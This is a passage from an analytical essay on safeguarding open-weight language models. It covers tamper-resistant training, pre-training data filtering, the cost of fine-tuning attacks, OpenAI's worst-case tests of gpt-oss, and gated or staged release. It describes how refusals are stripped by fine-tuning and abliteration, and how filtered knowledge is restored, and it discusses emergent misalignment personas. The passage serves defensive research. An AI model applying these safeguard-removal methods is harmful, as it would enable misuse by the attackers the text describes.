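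Keeping an ability out of a model is in principle easier than protecting a refusal, because the attacker has to restore the missing knowledge. How much they have to restore depends on whether the knowledge is really gone, and experience with unlearning suggests that training a finished model often only hides it. Filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data avoids this problem, since the model never learns it. TamperBench tested only defences of refusals, so its poor results don't apply to filtered models.

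Protecting one safeguard can also weaken another. The second TAR model, trained to lack knowledge of biological weapons, gave harmful answers to 18.8% of requests on a general benchmark, compared with 4.3% for the original Llama. Qi, Wei and colleagues suspect that the extra training undid some of the model's refusal training, much as ordinary fine-tuning does.

A model that resists emergent misalignment would keep its benign character after fine-tuning. If it were fine-tuned on bad car advice, it should still give a bored user safe suggestions. None of the studies above tested this. They fine-tuned defended models and then measured dangerous knowledge or compliance with harmful requests, and neither measure would reveal sinister answers to innocent questions.

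TAR's method could in theory be adapted by having the inner loop fine-tune a copy on narrow bad data and the outer loop penalise sinister answers to unrelated questions. But the developer would have to choose which bad data to use, and TAR has been sensitive to differences between the attacks simulated in training and those tried later. In the closest existing result, researchers built inoculation into an earlier stage of training, but that experiment concerned risky data and did not include an attacker trying to defeat the inoculation.

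### What resistance does for the clinic

Fine-tuning on consultation notes is a much weaker threat than a deliberate attack, so a defence that fails against the hobbyist might still help the clinic. Qi, Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish a worst-case security problem, in which the developer must stop every attacker, from an average-case safety problem, in which ordinary users remove safeguards by accident. They count protection against accidents as progress.

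TamperBench gives some support to this. CRL is a defence against attackers, but it reduced average harmfulness only after well-meaning fine-tuning, and moderately, to 0.26 from 0.35 for the undefended Llama. After malicious fine-tuning, both models averaged 0.85. The automatic search picked the most damaging settings in the benign tests too, so a typical clinic would probably see less harm with either model.

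Another test resembles the case of a clinic that downloads a dataset with a few poisoned examples. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of the data harmful. Booster looks for weights that harmful data barely affects. With its settings tuned for this weaker attack, it lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama base model. A similarly tuned version of TAR lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences.

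For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues checked whether a defended model could still learn something harmless. They fine-tuned two TAR models on economics texts.

| Model | Economics, before | Economics, after | Protected knowledge, before | Protected knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, biosecurity | 59.7% | 64.7% | 28.1% | 30.1% |
| TAR, chemical security | 58.6% | 62.8% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

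Both models learned economics, and their accuracy on questions about the protected knowledge stayed near chance. But the test was easy, because economics has little to do with biology and the learning rate was a tenth of that used in a typical attack. When Qi, Wei and colleagues trained the biosecurity model on material from the set it was supposed to remember, much of the protected knowledge came back. A biology teacher who fine-tunes such a model on a harmless textbook might therefore undo the safeguard accidentally.

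The defence can also damage the teacher's model. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when TAR blocked an attack, the attacked model usually lost its general abilities too, an effect that SEAM is designed to produce. They consider this acceptable for an attacker, but warn that well-meaning users must keep protected material out of their data or risk a model that performs poorly. A hospital that studies infectious diseases could hardly follow that advice, because some of the protected material would be close to its daily work.

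Most makers of derivatives would notice the loss of general ability first. The released TAR model answers fewer than half as many MMLU-Pro questions correctly as the ordinary Llama. A clinic that tried both on its letters would choose the ordinary Llama, whose refusals would be as easy to weaken as before. CRL avoids that problem, leaving the score at about 45%, but a clinic would have to find a defended version of the model it wants. Developers would help more by building such a defence into the version that everyone downloads.

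## Withholding knowledge or weights before release

A developer can also limit what the hobbyist obtains, either by withholding the weights or by keeping dangerous text out of the training data, so that the model can provide less of that information once its refusals are removed.

Tamper resistance is a property of the finished weights, however the developer produced it, so data filtering counts as a form of it and withholding the weights does not. Casper and colleagues count both filtering and tamper-resistant training as defences against tampering, but treat them as separate fields. TAR alters a model that has already learned the dangerous material, while filtering alters the training data.

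### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch to test whether filtering the training data could leave them durably ignorant of biology relevant to weapons. They used expert knowledge close to the dangerous kind as a harmless stand-in, starting with 24,453 scientific papers on such subjects. A language model picked out 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 of them.

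The filter first runs a plain text search on every training document and keeps any that contain fewer than two of the terms, which was about 92% of the main collection. A slower classifier then estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. Because the classifier runs on so few documents, building and running the whole pipeline took less than 1% of the computing power used to train a model.

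On a labelled test set, the text search alone caught 98% of the documents with unwanted knowledge, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model with a "strong" filter that removed every document the search flagged. Their "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion tokens, which came from a mix with more science, it used the classifier to keep about half of the flagged documents.

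Each model had 6.9 billion weights. The researchers tested them on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. They found that always picking the longest answer would score 46%, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, leaving 868. In a second version, they hid the options and checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25% on both versions.

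| Model | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models scored close to chance, and they lost little or no general knowledge. But the unfiltered model also had little of the knowledge the filter targeted. Llama 3.1 8B, a commercial model of similar size, scores 64.6% with the options shown, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a competitive model.

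O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the biology papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models still lacked much of the withheld knowledge throughout. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by earlier defences, such as Circuit Breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal states when it processes dangerous text.

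In another test the researchers fine-tuned the same models on Wikipedia articles, which is closer to what a good-faith maker does. Circuit Breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. A clinic could not restore the filtered knowledge by accident unless its own data contained it.

### What 300 million tokens cost

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. For the attack on a model with 6.9 billion weights, that comes to

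6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An accelerator chip of the kind used to train these models might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so one chip would finish in about 31,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. The real attacks were less efficient and took about 17 hours on two chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the estimated run would cost about $26 and the real run about $102.

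Computing power is hardly an obstacle for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a large amount, and that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect data to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they think material on real weapons would be harder still to assemble. They may be right, but the $200,000 also paid for the test questions, and the papers used in the attack came from the public medical literature. Casper and colleagues leave open whether getting the data would delay an attacker much.

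Testing stopped at 10,000 steps, and a better attack might need fewer. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found that far less fine-tuning could undo filtering. The study removed medical documents, another harmless stand-in, from the training data of models with up to a billion weights, then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, which by the same arithmetic takes a second and a half of computing.

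The two results differ by a factor of 3,000, but they measure different things. A model gets better at predicting medical papers as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and phrasing, probably long before it can pass an exam. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also much smaller. I wouldn't treat either number as the resistance of filtered models in general, because the result depends heavily on what the tester counts as recovery.

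Glarou and Jaggi also strengthened filtering by following every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. In the smallest model, the method only tripled the number of tokens needed, so it may work even better at commercial scale. However, training a model of the largest size on 2.09 million tokens still takes only about half a minute of computing.

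Another refinement is to remove single words or parts of words (tokens) instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical tokens from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model was so poor at medicine that an unfiltered one could match it with a 7,000th of the computing power, compared with about a 30th when they removed whole documents. Those ratios describe how little the model learns in pre-training and don't carry over to fine-tuning attacks. In Glarou and Jaggi's billion-weight model, token filtering only about doubled the number of tokens an attacker needed.

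### When the facts are in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit Breaking did better because it also stops a model from using a dangerous passage in its prompt. Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that included the abstract.

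O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model's search tool can find a document, so can the person using the model. This is a good answer for a single fact, but a weaker one for a long task that requires knowing what to look for and noticing when a source is wrong. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search the web better than novices do, and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested whether the same is true of large models. If it is, filtering would still make a model with a search tool less useful to an attacker.

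### Why filtering does little for character

O'Brien and colleagues recommend filtering training data to remove precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. They doubt that filtering works for propensities, such as abusive language or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. To check, they attacked two small models from another research group, one of them trained on data without toxic and harmful text. That model was only slightly harder than the other to fine-tune into compliance, and much easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. Bengio and colleagues likewise judge that filtering may work better against help with weapons than against offensive text.

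A model needs many facts to help with a weapon but hardly any to stop refusing, so abliteration should work as easily on a filtered model as on any other. Developers also wouldn't think of removing the knowledge needed to write the hobbyist's murder scene or a phishing email.

Filtering is no better suited to emergent misalignment. If that behaviour comes from a malicious persona learned in pre-training, the model could have picked it up from novels, court reports, history and online arguments. A developer could not remove all of those and still have a useful model. The bad advice that brings out the persona comes later, in data from the derivative's maker, and concerns ordinary subjects such as headaches and car repair.

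Removing examples of bad behaviour might backfire, because a model may need to have seen abuse to recognise and decline it. Removing knowledge doesn't seem to carry the same risk. Rathi and Radford found that models trained without medical text learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

If the clinic's fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals, filtering still limits how much the model can explain about biological weapons. But the model can explain how to poison someone, because it needs information about dangerous doses to draft medical letters.

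### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

Developers usually test an open-weight model as they intend to release it, with its refusals in place, which reveals little about what others could turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested for the worst case before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. The company removed the refusals from the larger of the two gpt-oss models and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The test was meant to match what an expert team could do if it had millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model itself.

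They compared the result with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, a model that OpenAI kept on its own servers. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

In biology, the harm-tuned model generally scored highest among the open models, mostly by small margins. It scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1. Training for hacking made little difference. No version beat o3 at hacking, and none completed a simulated network attack without hints.

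Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models, without substantially advancing them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, but the company did not publish the harm-tuned weights.

The comparison was rough because the rival open models didn't get the same tuning. Their worst cases were probably worse than their scores indicated, and gpt-oss's advantage was probably smaller than it looked. OpenAI also chose most of the tests and had an interest in the outcome. Still, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test.

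The work also describes a case in which partial filtering seemed to have little effect. OpenAI had filtered the training data of gpt-oss for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Halving a dataset may leave enough for a model to learn from.

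A worst-case test is designed around people who misalign a model deliberately. A developer could help the clinic at much lower cost by fine-tuning the model on a few harmless datasets before release and publishing how much its refusal rate fell.

### Gated, staged and refused release

If such a test goes badly, the developer can refuse to release the weights, release them in stages, or give them only to approved applicants. These measures all reach the hobbyist, who can't abliterate weights he doesn't have, even if he would ignore a licence and the weights would be easy to modify. Licences and tamper resistance are therefore not the only measures aimed at deliberate makers, even if filtering counts as tamper resistance.

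Requiring people to apply for access is a fragile safeguard, because one careless or disloyal recipient can leak the file. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks the weights were circulating publicly. Restricting access may be better suited to materials that fewer people want. For example, people have to apply for the collection of biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the documents their filter had removed, since those documents could help someone undo the filtering.

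Staged release gives the developer time to learn from a small audience before it does something irreversible. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the full model in November. Casper and colleagues describe several possible intermediate steps, though the last three in the table still have unsolved technical problems and may never become practical for large models:

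| Step before full release | What outsiders can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limited trial | Use the model, if selected | A small group may miss problems |
| Fine-tuning service | Train the model on the developer's servers | Makers must hand over their data |
| Split deployment | Run part of the model themselves | Slow, and attackers may reconstruct the hidden part |
| Locking to approved hardware | Run the model on certified machines | Needs specialised, secure equipment |
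| Encrypted weights | Run a model they can't read | Practical only for very small models so far |

A fine-tuning service seems the most useful of these measures for finding accidental misalignment. Customers would train the model on real business data, and the developer could measure refusals before and after each job. If harmless jobs weakened refusals, the developer could change the training method or the weights before release. The service doesn't prevent misuse by itself, since Qi and colleagues used one to weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, but the developer can inspect customers' data and close their accounts.

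Withholding knowledge or weights also hinders people who make derivatives in good faith. The clinic may not be allowed to send 20,000 consultation notes to a company's servers, and privacy may have been its reason for choosing an open-weight model. A small organisation may wait months for approval, or be refused because it has no research record. Independent scientists lose access too. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 enabled outside safety research on a near-frontier model, and much of the evidence about safety drift and abliteration comes from experiments that need the weights.

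Filtering has a narrower drawback, which affects people who work close to the filtered subject, such as the staff of an infectious-disease hospital. They could fine-tune the missing knowledge back in for legitimate reasons, but doing so would undo the safeguard.

### If a rival releases anyway

Any of these measures may fail because the hobbyist can download another model instead. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If so, a developer that withholds its best model may delay the spread of a capability by months, and withholding a model no better than its open rivals may achieve nothing.

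OpenAI used similar reasoning when it released gpt-oss, since the model added little to what others had already published. But every developer can make the same argument in turn. If each new open model scores 3 points higher than the previous best on a test of dangerous knowledge, each increase looks small, but ten releases add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this accumulation and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

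How much a rival's open model undermines withholding depends on what the developer withholds. Someone who wants an uncensored story-writer can use any of dozens of models, so withholding one doesn't stop them. Someone who needs rare expertise can use only the most capable open models, and there may be just two or three. An attacker has to supply the knowledge himself if the developers of all of them filter that subject out of the training data, but he can use any model whose developer didn't.

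Rival models matter less for accidental misalignment. The clinic will probably pick a popular model that writes good letters. It isn't looking for the one with the most dangerous knowledge, so it benefits from whatever its chosen model's developer left out.
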